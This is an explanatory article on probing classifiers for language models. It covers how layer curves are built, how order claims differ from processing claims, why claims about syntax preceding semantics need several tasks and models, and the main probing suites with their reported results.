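# How many probing tasks a claim about layer-wise representation needs

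## Probing classifiers, layers and the claim of hierarchical processing

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a finished language model. It uses only those vectors to predict some property of the input text, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If it predicts well on new text, the vectors hold information about the property in a form that a simple method can read out. A language model is a stack of layers, so researchers can repeat the test at every layer and compare the scores. Many of these comparisons used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Researchers have concluded from them that language models process text in stages, with grammar in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones, but they have often tested only a few properties to reach this conclusion.

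Probing is older than BERT. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers* (2022), traces it to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon applied it to neural machine translation systems, which had no explicit grammatical component to inspect. BERT then became the standard model to study. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of language models and found that BERT and its variants supplied 58 per cent of the results. Their database holds 27 probing studies of BERT-like models from 2022 but only 11 from 2023, a drop they connect with Belinkov's criticism of the method.

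### Layers and vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each token. In BERT, this starting vector combines an entry for the token with entries for its position and its segment of the input (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, *A Primer in BERTology*, 2020). Researchers call these starting vectors layer 0. Neighbouring words don't affect them, so "bank" has the same entry in "the bank of the river" and "the bank refused the loan".

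Each layer above layer 0 takes in a row of vectors, one per token, and outputs a new row of the same length. Self-attention computes a weighted combination of the information at all the tokens for each token, and a further network transforms the result. The layer then adds its output to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it, so information present at layer 3 can still be there at layer 9. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24. An input of ten tokens therefore has 130 vectors in BERT-base, ten at layer 0 and ten at each of the 12 layers above it.

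The vector for "bank" depends on the words around it from layer 1 upwards. Researchers call such vectors contextual. Older systems such as GloVe use static vectors, so "bank" has the same vector wherever it occurs. BERT uses context from both sides of a word, whereas GPT-type models use only the words to the left, so their vector for "bank" in "the bank refused the loan" contains nothing about the loan.

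All of these are vectors for words in context, but some studies instead probe sentence vectors, which each represent a whole sentence. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers commonly use the marker's vector as the sentence vector, though they can also average the vectors of all the tokens. Sentence vectors suit questions about the whole sentence, such as its length or the tense of its main verb, while vectors for words in context suit questions about one word or a pair of words. Results for one kind of vector do not carry over easily to the other. A probe may fail to recover some detail about the seventh word from a sentence vector but succeed with that word's own vector, because the sentence vector has to fit information about the whole sentence into the same few hundred numbers.

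### One probing experiment, step by step

A probing task consists of a labelled dataset and a prediction to make from a model's vectors. In Belinkov's notation, *f*ₗ(*x*) is the vector that the model *f* produces at layer *l* for the input *x*, and the probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a predicted property *z*. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) probed BERT-base with part-of-speech tagging as one of the tasks. The labels for this task came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word.

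1. Freeze the model. BERT's weights stay exactly as its original training left them. If they could change while the probe was learning, BERT would adapt its vectors to the tagging task, and the score would describe the adapted model.
2. Extract the vectors. The researcher runs each sentence through BERT and stores one vector per word from the chosen layer. BERT cuts some words into several pieces, and Liu and colleagues used the vector of the last piece.
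3. Train the probe. It receives a vector and the correct tag, over and over, for the words in the training sentences. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. They kept the probe this simple on purpose, to measure what is easy to extract. It receives one word's vector at a time, so any use it makes of context must come from context that BERT has already put into that vector.
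4. Test the probe on held-out sentences, which played no part in its training, and record the share of words that it tags correctly.
5. Repeat with a new probe for every layer. For BERT-base that makes 13 probes, counting layer 0.
6. Plot the 13 scores against the layer number. The result is a layer curve.

The table shows the layer curve for this experiment. For comparison, it also shows curves for the same tagging task on a second dataset, the English Web Treebank, and for coreference, where the probe takes the vectors of two words and predicts whether they refer to the same person or thing.

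| Layer of BERT-base | Parts of speech, Penn Treebank (%) | Parts of speech, English Web Treebank (%) | Coreference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 86.77 | 74.93 |
| 1 | 93.80 | 90.58 | 75.35 |
| 2 | 95.76 | 93.72 | 75.19 |
| 3 | 96.08 | 94.30 | 75.83 |
| 4 | 96.57 | 94.58 | 76.14 |
| 5 | 96.68 | 94.93 | 76.35 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 95.15 | 75.95 |
| 7 | 96.92 | 95.12 | 75.37 |
| 8 | 96.80 | 95.21 | 76.39 |
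| 9 | 96.68 | 94.94 | 76.62 |
| 10 | 96.54 | 94.51 | 76.84 |
| 11 | 96.40 | 94.31 | 76.88 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 93.86 | 76.78 |
| GloVe (static vectors) | 90.49 | 83.93 | 72.96 |

On the Penn Treebank, layer 0 scores about 90 per cent, roughly the same as GloVe, because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech and a probe can tag them without context. The first two layers add 5.8 points, and the best later layer adds only another 1.2. Scores from layer 4 to layer 11 lie within about half a point of each other. Layer 6 scores highest, but only 0.03 points above layer 7, a gap that might well reverse if the probe were trained from another random start. On the English Web Treebank, the same task peaks at layer 8, by an equally small margin. The claim that a linear probe can read most parts of speech from layer 2 onwards is therefore much better supported than the claim that parts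 of speech are at layer 6.

Probing results also depend on the model. With the same kind of probe on the same Penn Treebank task, OpenAI's first GPT model, which also has 12 layers, never scored above 93.82 per cent. Liu and colleagues take its weak results across the suite as a sign that context from both sides is crucial, but its training data was also smaller than BERT's and all in lower case.

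### The classical sequence of steps

Before neural models became standard, engineers commonly built language software as a pipeline of separate programs. Given the sentence "Maria Lopez told the board in Lyon that she would resign", a part-of-speech tagger labels "told" as a verb and "board" as a noun. A parser works out the grammatical structure, including that "Maria Lopez" is the subject of "told" and whether "in Lyon" attaches to "board" or to "told". An entity recogniser marks Maria Lopez as a person and Lyon as a place. Semantic role labelling identifies Lopez as the teller, the board as the hearer and the resignation as the message. Coreference resolution links "she" to Maria Lopez. Engineers chose the order of these programs, and later ones took the output of earlier ones as input, so a mistake by the tagger could cause errors in every later step.

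BERT learned from raw text, mainly by predicting masked words, and no part of it was designed for tagging or parsing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, nevertheless reported that its layers follow the classical order, from parts of speech up to coreference. The idea is attractive because it would mean that a network trained only on text breaks the problem down in much the same way as engineers had. It has also had practical uses. Belinkov describes a question-answering system that processes the question and the passage separately in the lower layers and joins them only in the higher layers, partly because probing had suggested that lower layers deal with local information.

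Later work has kept a looser version of the idea. Graichen and colleagues found 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to read, most often in the middle layers. Those studies typically describe the middle layers as stronger for syntax and do not claim that other layers lack it, which fits a gradual, overlapping change better than separate stages. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites results that challenge the original idea more strongly, including a finding that grammatical features are spread throughout the layers of GPT-2 and a warning that some reported layer effects may be artefacts of word position and training. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points to earlier analyses in which semantic signals were not always strongest at the final layer, so meaning does not reliably come last either. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding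 in LLMs* (2026) says it is still an open question what kind of linguistic processing happens in the deeper layers of current models.

### Order claims and processing claims

The statement that a model's layers repeat the classical sequence can mean two things. The order claim is that some properties become readable at earlier layers than others. The processing claim is that the model computes the later properties from the earlier ones, as the old pipelines did. Tenney and colleagues switch between the two within a few lines, writing first that part-of-speech tags are "processed earliest" and then that basic syntactic information "appears earlier in the network". Their probes tested only the order claim. They also warn that the presence of a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

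The table above is enough to support a modest claim about order. Parts of speech score best at layer 6 or 8, before coreference, which scores best at layer 11. Even this claim needs care, because the coreference score rises by less than two points over the whole model. It is odd to say that a property "appears" at layer 11 when layer 0 does nearly as well.

A processing claim is much stronger than an order claim. Suppose BERT links "she" to "Maria Lopez" by matching a pronoun to a nearby name that is usually a woman's, and needs several layers to collect the evidence. Part-of-speech information might become readable in the same vectors at an earlier layer without being used in the match. The order claim would then be true even though the processing claim was false. Conversely, BERT might rely on grammatical information stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read, in which case the probe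 would place the property too late or miss it altogether.

If BERT computes coreference from parts of speech, then erasing part-of-speech information from the vectors at layer 4 should damage coreference in higher layers. A claim about order alone is compatible with any outcome of that experiment. Testing a processing claim therefore requires intervening in the model. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19 per cent of the work they reviewed.

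### Levels, suites and the dispute

Researchers usually state both kinds of claim in more general terms than "parts of speech" and "coreference". They sort their tasks into levels, most often surface (sentence length, for example), syntactic and semantic, and then report that syntax comes before semantics. The evidence for such a statement comes from the suite, the set of probing tasks in the study. Liu and colleagues used seventeen tasks, and Tenney and colleagues used eight. A suite's breadth is the number of different properties it covers, which can differ from the number of datasets. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), a study of Dutch and multilingual BERT, used four tasks on six datasets, and the two extra datasets added no new property.

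Researchers decide which level a phenomenon belongs to, and their decisions differ. Graichen and colleagues class negation as syntax, along with words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or questioning context. They point out that another group, which built a large benchmark of probing tasks, classes negation as reasoning and the licensing of words like "ever" as semantics. An early peak for "ever" would therefore be evidence of early syntax under the first classification and of early semantics under the second.

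Studies that used different suites have also reached different conclusions. Rogers and colleagues compared three 2019 studies of BERT, each of which used a different suite. Two placed basic syntactic information, such as the division of a sentence into short phrases, in the lower layers, while Liu and colleagues got their best scores for phrase division and part-of-speech tagging in the middle layers. Collecting more results does not necessarily settle such conflicts. Graichen and colleagues gathered over 3,000 results, but when they divided the studies of internal mechanisms by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and too mixed to combine. A single composite score can also hide large differences between the phenomena it averages.

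One view is that a handful of tasks cannot represent "syntax" or "semantics", because each task reflects the peculiarities of its dataset and a different handful might have produced a different order. Another is that a few well-understood tasks are more useful than a large suite whose layer curves disagree for reasons nobody can explain.

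## Stating the claim, and the tasks that each kind of claim requires

The number of tasks a probing study needs depends on the claim it makes. One task can be enough to show that a probe can read parts of speech from layer 4 of BERT-base. Showing that language models in general handle grammar before meaning would require many tasks and many models. The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the minimum design for each.

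| | Claim | Example | Minimum design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One property is readable at a given layer | "A linear probe can read parts of speech from layer 4 of BERT-base." | One valid task |
| 2 | One property becomes readable before another | "In BERT-base, the phrase directly above a word becomes readable before the next phrase up." | A matched pair of tasks |
| 3 | One level precedes another | "In BERT-base, syntax becomes readable before semantics." | Several tasks for each level |
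| 4 | Language models in general follow the order | "In language models, syntax becomes readable before semantics." | Several tasks for each level, in many models and languages |
| 5 | Later layers compute with what earlier layers found | "BERT-base uses parts of speech from its lower layers to resolve coreference." | An intervention on the model |

Claims 2, 3 and 4 are order claims, and claim 5 is a processing claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers specify the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. A probe estimates how well a classifier can decode a property, not how the model's output would change if someone altered that property.

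### One property at one layer

A claim about one property at one layer needs only one task, but the task must measure that property and the score needs a baseline. For example, if a probe at layer 4 tags 90 per cent of the words in the Penn Treebank correctly, that does not show that layers 1 to 4 added part-of-speech information, since a probe at layer 0 does just as well.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a model declines a user's request, to illustrate what such a result supports. If a probe can predict from one layer's vectors whether the model will refuse, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal. A failed probe supports even less. As Tenney and colleagues warn, one failed probe cannot establish, for example, that layer 2 contains no information about coreference.

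### Two properties and the matched pair

To show that one property becomes readable at an earlier layer than another, a researcher has to compare two tasks, and any other difference between the tasks could also explain the result. Parts of speech and coreference make a poor pair for this reason. The tagging probe classifies one word into one of several dozen tags, while the coreference probe classifies a pair of words as coreferent or not. Coreference may peak later in BERT because it concerns meaning, or because it links words that are far apart.

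The two tasks in a matched pair use the same sentences, probe, probe input and ideally the same set of labels, and differ only in the property being probed. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022), for example, compares predicting the position of a word's grammatical head (the word it depends on) with predicting the position of that head's own head. The researcher also has to define "before" in advance by choosing a depth statistic, a single number that summarises where in the model a task is placed, such as the best-scoring layer. Two reasonable statistics can order the same pair differently.

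### A graded series

A study can match more than two tasks in this way. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) used four tasks that form a series. For each word, the probe predicted the part of speech and the labels of the three nearest constituents (phrases) above the word in the grammatical tree, called its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. For example, in "Maria Lopez told the board in Lyon that she would resign", the word "Lyon" is a proper noun. Its parent is a noun phrase consisting of "Lyon" alone, and its grandparent is the prepositional phrase "in Lyon". Its great-grandparent is a verb phrase if Lopez spoke in Lyon, but a noun phrase if "in Lyon" describes the board.

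They ran these tasks on four recurrent neural networks, an older type of model that reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward. One network had learned to parse sentences, one to label semantic roles, one to translate English into German and one to predict words. Three of them had four layers above the input vectors, and the semantic-role network had eight, which count as four if taken in pairs. Blevins and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, on text outside the networks' training data. Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 300 units, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss.

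The table shows the best-scoring layer for each task, with the accuracy at that layer in brackets. The baseline gives each word its most frequent label, whatever the context.

| Task | Baseline (%) | Parser | Semantic roles | Translation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 0 (99.9) | 1 (90.6) | 1 (92.7) | 2 (93.6) |
| Parent | 81.9 | 3 (93.8) | 2 (88.9) | 3 (90.9) | 2 (92.3) |
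| Grandparent | 54.2 | 4 (82.5) | 3 (75.5) | 4 (77.8) | 2 (78.6) |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 4 (71.8) | 3 (64.5) | 4 (67.5) | 2 (64.2) |

In the semantic-role and translation networks, the peak moves to a deeper layer as the phrase gets higher in the syntax tree, except that grandparents and great-grandparents share a layer. The parser has a similar pattern, but its first step is not evidence, because the parser receives the correct part-of-speech tags as input and layer 0 is bound to predict them almost perfectly. In the language model, all four tasks peak at layer 2. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a correspondence between network depth and syntactic depth "in every case". On their conference poster, Blevins and colleagues limit the finding to "most models", which fits the results better.

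However, the best-scoring layer is a coarse statistic in a network with only four layers, and comparing the accuracies at every layer gives more detail. In the language model, 65 per cent of the total rise in part-of-speech accuracy (from layer 0 to its peak) occurs by layer 1, compared with 54 per cent for parents, 39 per cent for grandparents and 21 per cent for great-grandparents. So the language model does follow the series, although its peaks do not show this. The semantic-role and translation networks also follow the full order on this measure, while the parent and grandparent tasks are about level in the parser.

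These results are stronger evidence than results from four unrelated tasks would be. The four tasks share the same words, sentences and probe, and the three constituent tasks also share a type of label, so there are fewer rival explanations for a difference in depth. The predicted order is also less likely to occur by chance with four tasks than with two. If every order were equally likely, the probability would be 1 in 24 for four tasks and 1 in 2 for two.

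Even so, other things change along the series besides height in the tree. The baseline falls from 88.0 to 45.1 per cent, so the higher labels are much harder to guess from the word alone. Higher phrases also cover more words, and a network may need more layers just to gather information from further away. To separate height from length, a researcher could compare low phrases that cover many words with high phrases that cover few.

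The larger limitation is that the series covers only syntactic height, which leaves out semantics and most of syntax. In a second experiment, Blevins and colleagues gave the probe two words and asked whether one was the grammatical head of the other. In the translation network, this task scored best at layer 1, with 73 per cent, and fell to 63 per cent in the layers above, whereas all three constituent tasks peaked at layer 3 or 4. The two experiments used different datasets and inputs, so they are not a matched comparison. But someone who had run only the second experiment would have placed "syntax" lower in that network than someone who had run only the first.

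### Why a claim about levels generalises from a sample

The claim that syntax precedes semantics concerns two populations of possible tasks, one syntactic and one semantic. They cover agreement, negation, word senses, the scope of "every" and many properties for which nobody has built a dataset. No study can include every task, so the tasks it does include have to represent the rest.

Psycholinguists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and finds that people spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds that people spell the verbs better. Each result may hold up when new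 people spell the same words, but it doesn't support a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because that conclusion assumes that any other choice of words would have given the same result.

The same argument applies to probing, with tasks in place of words and test sentences in place of people. One researcher might choose part-of-speech tagging to represent syntax and coreference to represent semantics. Another might choose great-grandparent phrases for syntax and labelling entities as people, places and so on for semantics. Tenney and colleagues found that many entity labels are already readable at layer 1 of BERT-large, so the second researcher could well find semantics first. Both results would be reproducible for the tasks chosen, but neither would be good evidence about the order of syntax and semantics in general.

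Adding test sentences does not solve the problem. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" occurred in lists of 20 words. It was right in 48.2 per cent of 500 trials. The usual formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*), where *q* is the share of correct answers and *N* the number of trials, gives about 4.4 percentage points. When the question was slightly reworded, GPT-4 was right 76.2 per cent of the time. The margin of error covered only the variation between lists, because the 500 trials all used the same wording.

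A large enough sample makes the error worse. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that if an analysis ignores the sampling of stimuli, its false positive rate can approach 100 per cent as the number of participants grows. In a probing study with enough sentences, almost any peculiarity of the two datasets will produce a statistically significant difference, which the researcher may mistake for a difference between two levels. *The generalizability crisis* describes the same mistake in psychology, where researchers routinely allow for differences between participants but seldom for differences between stimuli or tasks.

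Probing tasks count as a sample, just as stimuli do, because the researcher could have chosen others. Nobody can draw them at random from "semantics", since no list of semantic tasks exists. The lack of random selection makes matters worse, because researchers tend to use the datasets that are available. Five of the eight tasks that Tenney and colleagues used come from a single annotated collection, OntoNotes, and any oddity in its texts or annotation could affect all five.

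A claim about levels therefore needs several tasks per level. With only one each, a researcher cannot tell whether the gap between syntax and semantics is larger than the usual gap between two syntactic tasks. Each level needs at least two tasks, and more if tasks within a level differ widely. A researcher can estimate this variation and use it to choose the number of tasks. Someone who can't add tasks can still make a narrower claim, such as "Parts of speech become readable before coreference in BERT-base." This is less interesting than a claim about syntax and semantics, but it requires no assumption about tasks that the study left out.

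### From one model to language models in general

Models raise the same sampling problem as tasks. Probing the BERT-base that Google released provides evidence about one set of weights. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so a second run gives a different model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times and released all the models, so that others could check whether a finding holds for the training procedure in general or only for one model it produced. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 on most standard benchmarks, but it beat them all on one and did worse on another, perhaps partly because the training set-up was not identical. They also supply a statistical method that allows for variation between training runs and between test examples, but not between tasks, so probing 25 models on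 one task still provides evidence about only one task.

All 25 models share an architecture, a language and nearly the same training text. Claims about language models in general require models that vary in these respects too, and it isn't clear what a fair sample would look like. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the field has not agreed on what makes a sample of models representative. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the vast majority of work on model internals has covered three families of models, one of which processes images. The choice of language also matters. Finnish noun endings express much of what English expresses through word order and prepositions, so a property that requires context in English may be readable at layer 0 in Finnish.

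Layer positions may generalise less well than other findings. Trott examined attention heads, which are components of self-attention, in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of GPT-type models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at a similar point in every run, after about 2 billion tokens of training text. Their positions in the network varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes. Trott did not use probes, and the layer of a single head may well be less stable than the order of two properties. Still, the results show why a general claim has to specify whether it means layer number or relative depth, since layer 6 is halfway up BERT-base but only a quarter of the way up BERT-large.

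### From order to computation

A processing claim requires an intervention on the model, and no number of probing tasks can replace it. Joshi and colleagues give a general reason, which is that two correlated things may have a common cause. Layer 2 of a model might hold information about which words tend to occur together. If later layers used that information to work out parts of speech quickly and coreference slowly, probing would show the two properties in the classical order even though neither depended on the other. Twenty more tasks would produce twenty more layer curves, all open to the same explanation.

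Blevins and colleagues stay within this limit. They suggest that each layer may build a more abstract representation from the simpler syntactic information in the layer below, but they call this only "one possible explanation" of their series of results.

Researchers who run an intervention still need the other designs. If erasing part-of-speech information damages coreference in BERT-base, the result concerns two properties in one model, under the conditions of that experiment. It does not show that syntax in general precedes semantics. The broader claim that language models build meaning out of grammar would require interventions on several syntactic and several semantic properties, repeated in many models and languages.

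## Choosing tasks: the suites used for sentence vectors and for words in context

A researcher who needs several tasks for each level rarely builds them all. Four suites from 2016 to 2019 are common starting points, two for probing sentence vectors and two for probing vectors of words in context. Two of the four supplied the tasks for the best-known studies of BERT's layers. The suites cover different levels, so the choice of suite limits the claims a study can support.

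### Length, words and order

Researchers used to compare sentence vectors mainly by feeding them into applied tasks, such as sentiment analysis, to see which vectors gave the best results. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, objected that this comparison is too coarse, because a good result does not reveal what kind of information the vector holds. They probed for three basic facts about any sequence instead:

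- Length: the probe receives the sentence vector and picks one of eight length ranges, such as 5 to 8 words.
- Word content: the probe receives the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence.
- Word order: the probe receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words in the sentence, and predicts which comes first.

The sentences came from Wikipedia, with 150,000 for training, 25,000 for tuning and 25,000 for testing. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20.1 per cent on the length task and 50 per cent on the other two.

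For the word-content task, Adi and colleagues took each negative example, a word that is not in the sentence, from the words that served as positive examples for other sentences. When they had instead picked any absent word, the probe tended to memorise which words usually went with a "yes", without using the sentence.

The simplest sentence vector tested was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which is the same whatever the word order. The main alternative came from a recurrent network that compresses a sentence into one vector, from which a second network tries to rebuild the sentence. With this vector, the probe reached 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on length, depending on the vector's size, and up to 91 per cent on word order. The average did better than expected, with 45 to 65 per cent on length and 70 per cent on word order. On word content, small averaged vectors did much better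 than those from the recurrent network.

The averaged word vectors scored 70 per cent on word order, even though an average cannot store order. The probe had mostly learned which words tend to come first in English. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. When they shuffled the words in every sentence, the score for the average fell to chance. The average does carry information about sentence length, because word vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out, so an average over many words lies closer to zero than an average over a few.

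Without these extra experiments, the word-order score would have looked like a finding about the sentence vector. Adi and colleagues point out that their tasks cover only surface properties, not syntax or semantics, so the suite cannot support a claim about the order of levels.

### Ten tasks at three levels

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) expanded the idea to ten tasks and sorted them into surface, syntactic and semantic tasks. In all ten, the probe receives only the sentence vector. The table illustrates most of them with the sentence "At dawn the old guards opened the heavy gate."

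| Task | Level | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | One of six length ranges | The range that includes 9 words |
| Word content | Surface | Which one of 1,000 listed words the sentence contains | "gate", if no other word in the sentence is on the list |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | "At dawn the old guards opened heavy the gate": yes |
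| Tree depth | Syntactic | The number of levels in the grammatical tree, from 5 to 12 | A low number, since no clause sits inside another |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | The sequence of phrases at the top of the tree (19 common sequences or "other") | Prepositional phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop |
| Tense | Semantic | Whether the main verb is past or present | "opened": past |
| Subject number | Semantic | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural | "guards": plural |
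| Object number | Semantic | Whether the direct object of the main clause is singular or plural | "gate": singular |
| Semantic odd man out | Semantic | Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | "At dawn the old guards opened the heavy spoon": yes |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | Whether the two halves of the sentence have swapped places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": yes |

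Each task has 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each answer. The sentences come from a collection of books and are 5 to 28 words long. An automatic parser supplied the labels for tree depth, top constituents, tense and the two number tasks. Automatic labelling made datasets this large practical but introduced errors. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task and found that the parser had labelled 84 to 88 per cent correctly.

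Conneau and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so they selected sentences to remove the link between length and depth. One sentence of 22 tokens, for instance, has the minimum depth of 5. In the tense and number tasks, no target word occurs in both the training and the test sentences. A tense probe therefore has to recognise the past tense in verbs it has not seen as targets, rather than memorise that "opened" is past. For the odd-man-out task, they chose replacements that form word pairs about as common as the original ones, so that a probe could not detect a replacement just because the pair was rare. They also balanced the lengths of the two clauses in coordination inversion.

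They then compared three network designs, two recurrent and one convolutional (which combines neighbouring words through a sliding window). They trained each design in seven ways: to translate English into French, German or Finnish, to reproduce the input sentence, to predict the next sentence, to output a grammatical tree, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Including an untrained version of each design, they had 24 encoders. The table gives results for the stronger recurrent design, both untrained and trained to translate into German. The upper bound is the share of correct parser labels for five of the probing tasks, human accuracy for the three with altered sentences, and 100 per cent for the surface tasks.

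| Task | Guessing (%) | Average of word vectors (%) | Untrained network (%) | Translation network (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
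| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Semantic odd man out | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

The average of the word vectors scores 89.1 per cent on tense, only 1.4 points below the translation network, although it contains no information about which verb is the main one. It hardly needs that information, because in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs. The majority also gives the right answer for about three-quarters of subjects and objects. The precaution against memorising words worked as intended but could not remove this natural redundancy of English.

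Several scores also exceed the upper bound. If 15 per cent of the tense labels are wrong, a probe that always gave the true tense would score 85 per cent, so a score of 90.5 per cent means the probe reproduced some of the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues make this point about networks trained to output parse trees, which had learned from the same parser.

The odd-man-out results are harder to explain. The average is close to chance, as expected for a subtle semantic task, but an untrained network does as well as a trained one. It also judged 83 per cent of the sentences to be altered, and the researchers could not see why. Learning from translation therefore does not explain the rise in the score from 54 to 73 per cent.

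### Why simple tasks?

Conneau and colleagues prefer simple tasks to applied ones because success is easier to interpret, shortcuts are easier to control for, and the same tasks work for any model that outputs a sentence vector. A system that recognises subjective film reviews, by contrast, might rely on almost any feature of the text. As an example of a shortcut, they cite a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, on which checking only for negation words gives good accuracy.

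Their own results support this preference. The recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on the applied tasks, but it scored below the German translation network on nine of the ten probing tasks. The exception was word content, where it scored 87.3 per cent and the translation network scored 56.0. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector, word content was also the probing task that correlated positively with every applied task. An encoder may therefore do well in applications largely by retaining the words, so a study that used only applied tasks could easily overestimate how much grammar it encodes.

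Simple tasks reveal little about what the vectors are useful for, but this limitation is acceptable for a claim about where properties become readable. Even a simple task may not measure what its name suggests, as the tense results show.

### Edge probing: one or two spans of words

A probe on a sentence vector cannot tell where its information comes from. If it predicts a plural subject correctly, the clue may lie in the subject or in other nouns. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, avoided this problem with edge probing, a format in which the probe sees only the vectors of one or two spans of words. (The pipeline study of BERT by Tenney, Das and Pavlick later reran the same eight tasks to place them in its layers.)

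To probe for coreference in "Maria Lopez told the board in Lyon that she would resign", the researcher marks "Maria Lopez" as one span and "she" as another. A trainable weighted average reduces the vectors in each span to a single vector, and a small network then predicts whether the two spans refer to the same person. The probe receives no vectors from outside the spans, such as those for "told" or "the board". Because the researcher supplies the correct spans, the task is easier than the corresponding step in a working language system, which would have to find them first.

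Every task uses the same kind of probe and the same score, F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on the model's context-free vectors. The difference between a probe's score with context and this baseline shows how much context adds. The "with context" column below gives scores for a learned weighted mix of all BERT-base layers. ELMo is an older recurrent language model.

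| Task | What the probe labels | BERT-base without context | BERT-base with context | Gain | Gain for ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | One word | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Constituents | A phrase, e.g. as a verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between a word and its head, e.g. subject | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Entities | A name, e.g. as a person or place | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
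| Semantic roles | A participant's role in an event | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | The same | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | Attributes of a participant, e.g. whether it was aware of the event | 79.2 | 86.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | The same | 81.7 | 83.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
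| Relations | The real-world link between two things, e.g. cause and effect | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 | 22.1 |

The eight tasks take up ten rows because coreference and proto-roles each have two datasets. The hard pronouns appear in sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar alone does not determine who "they" refers to.

Tenney and colleagues conclude that context brings larger gains on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones, and that the models therefore represent syntax better than higher-level meaning. The contrast between constituents and proto-roles fits this conclusion well, but relations, a semantic task, show the largest gain of all. They attribute this to the fact that a single word such as "caused" often reveals the relation. To test this, they gave the context-free probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, which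 recovered more than 70 per cent of ELMo's advantage on this task.

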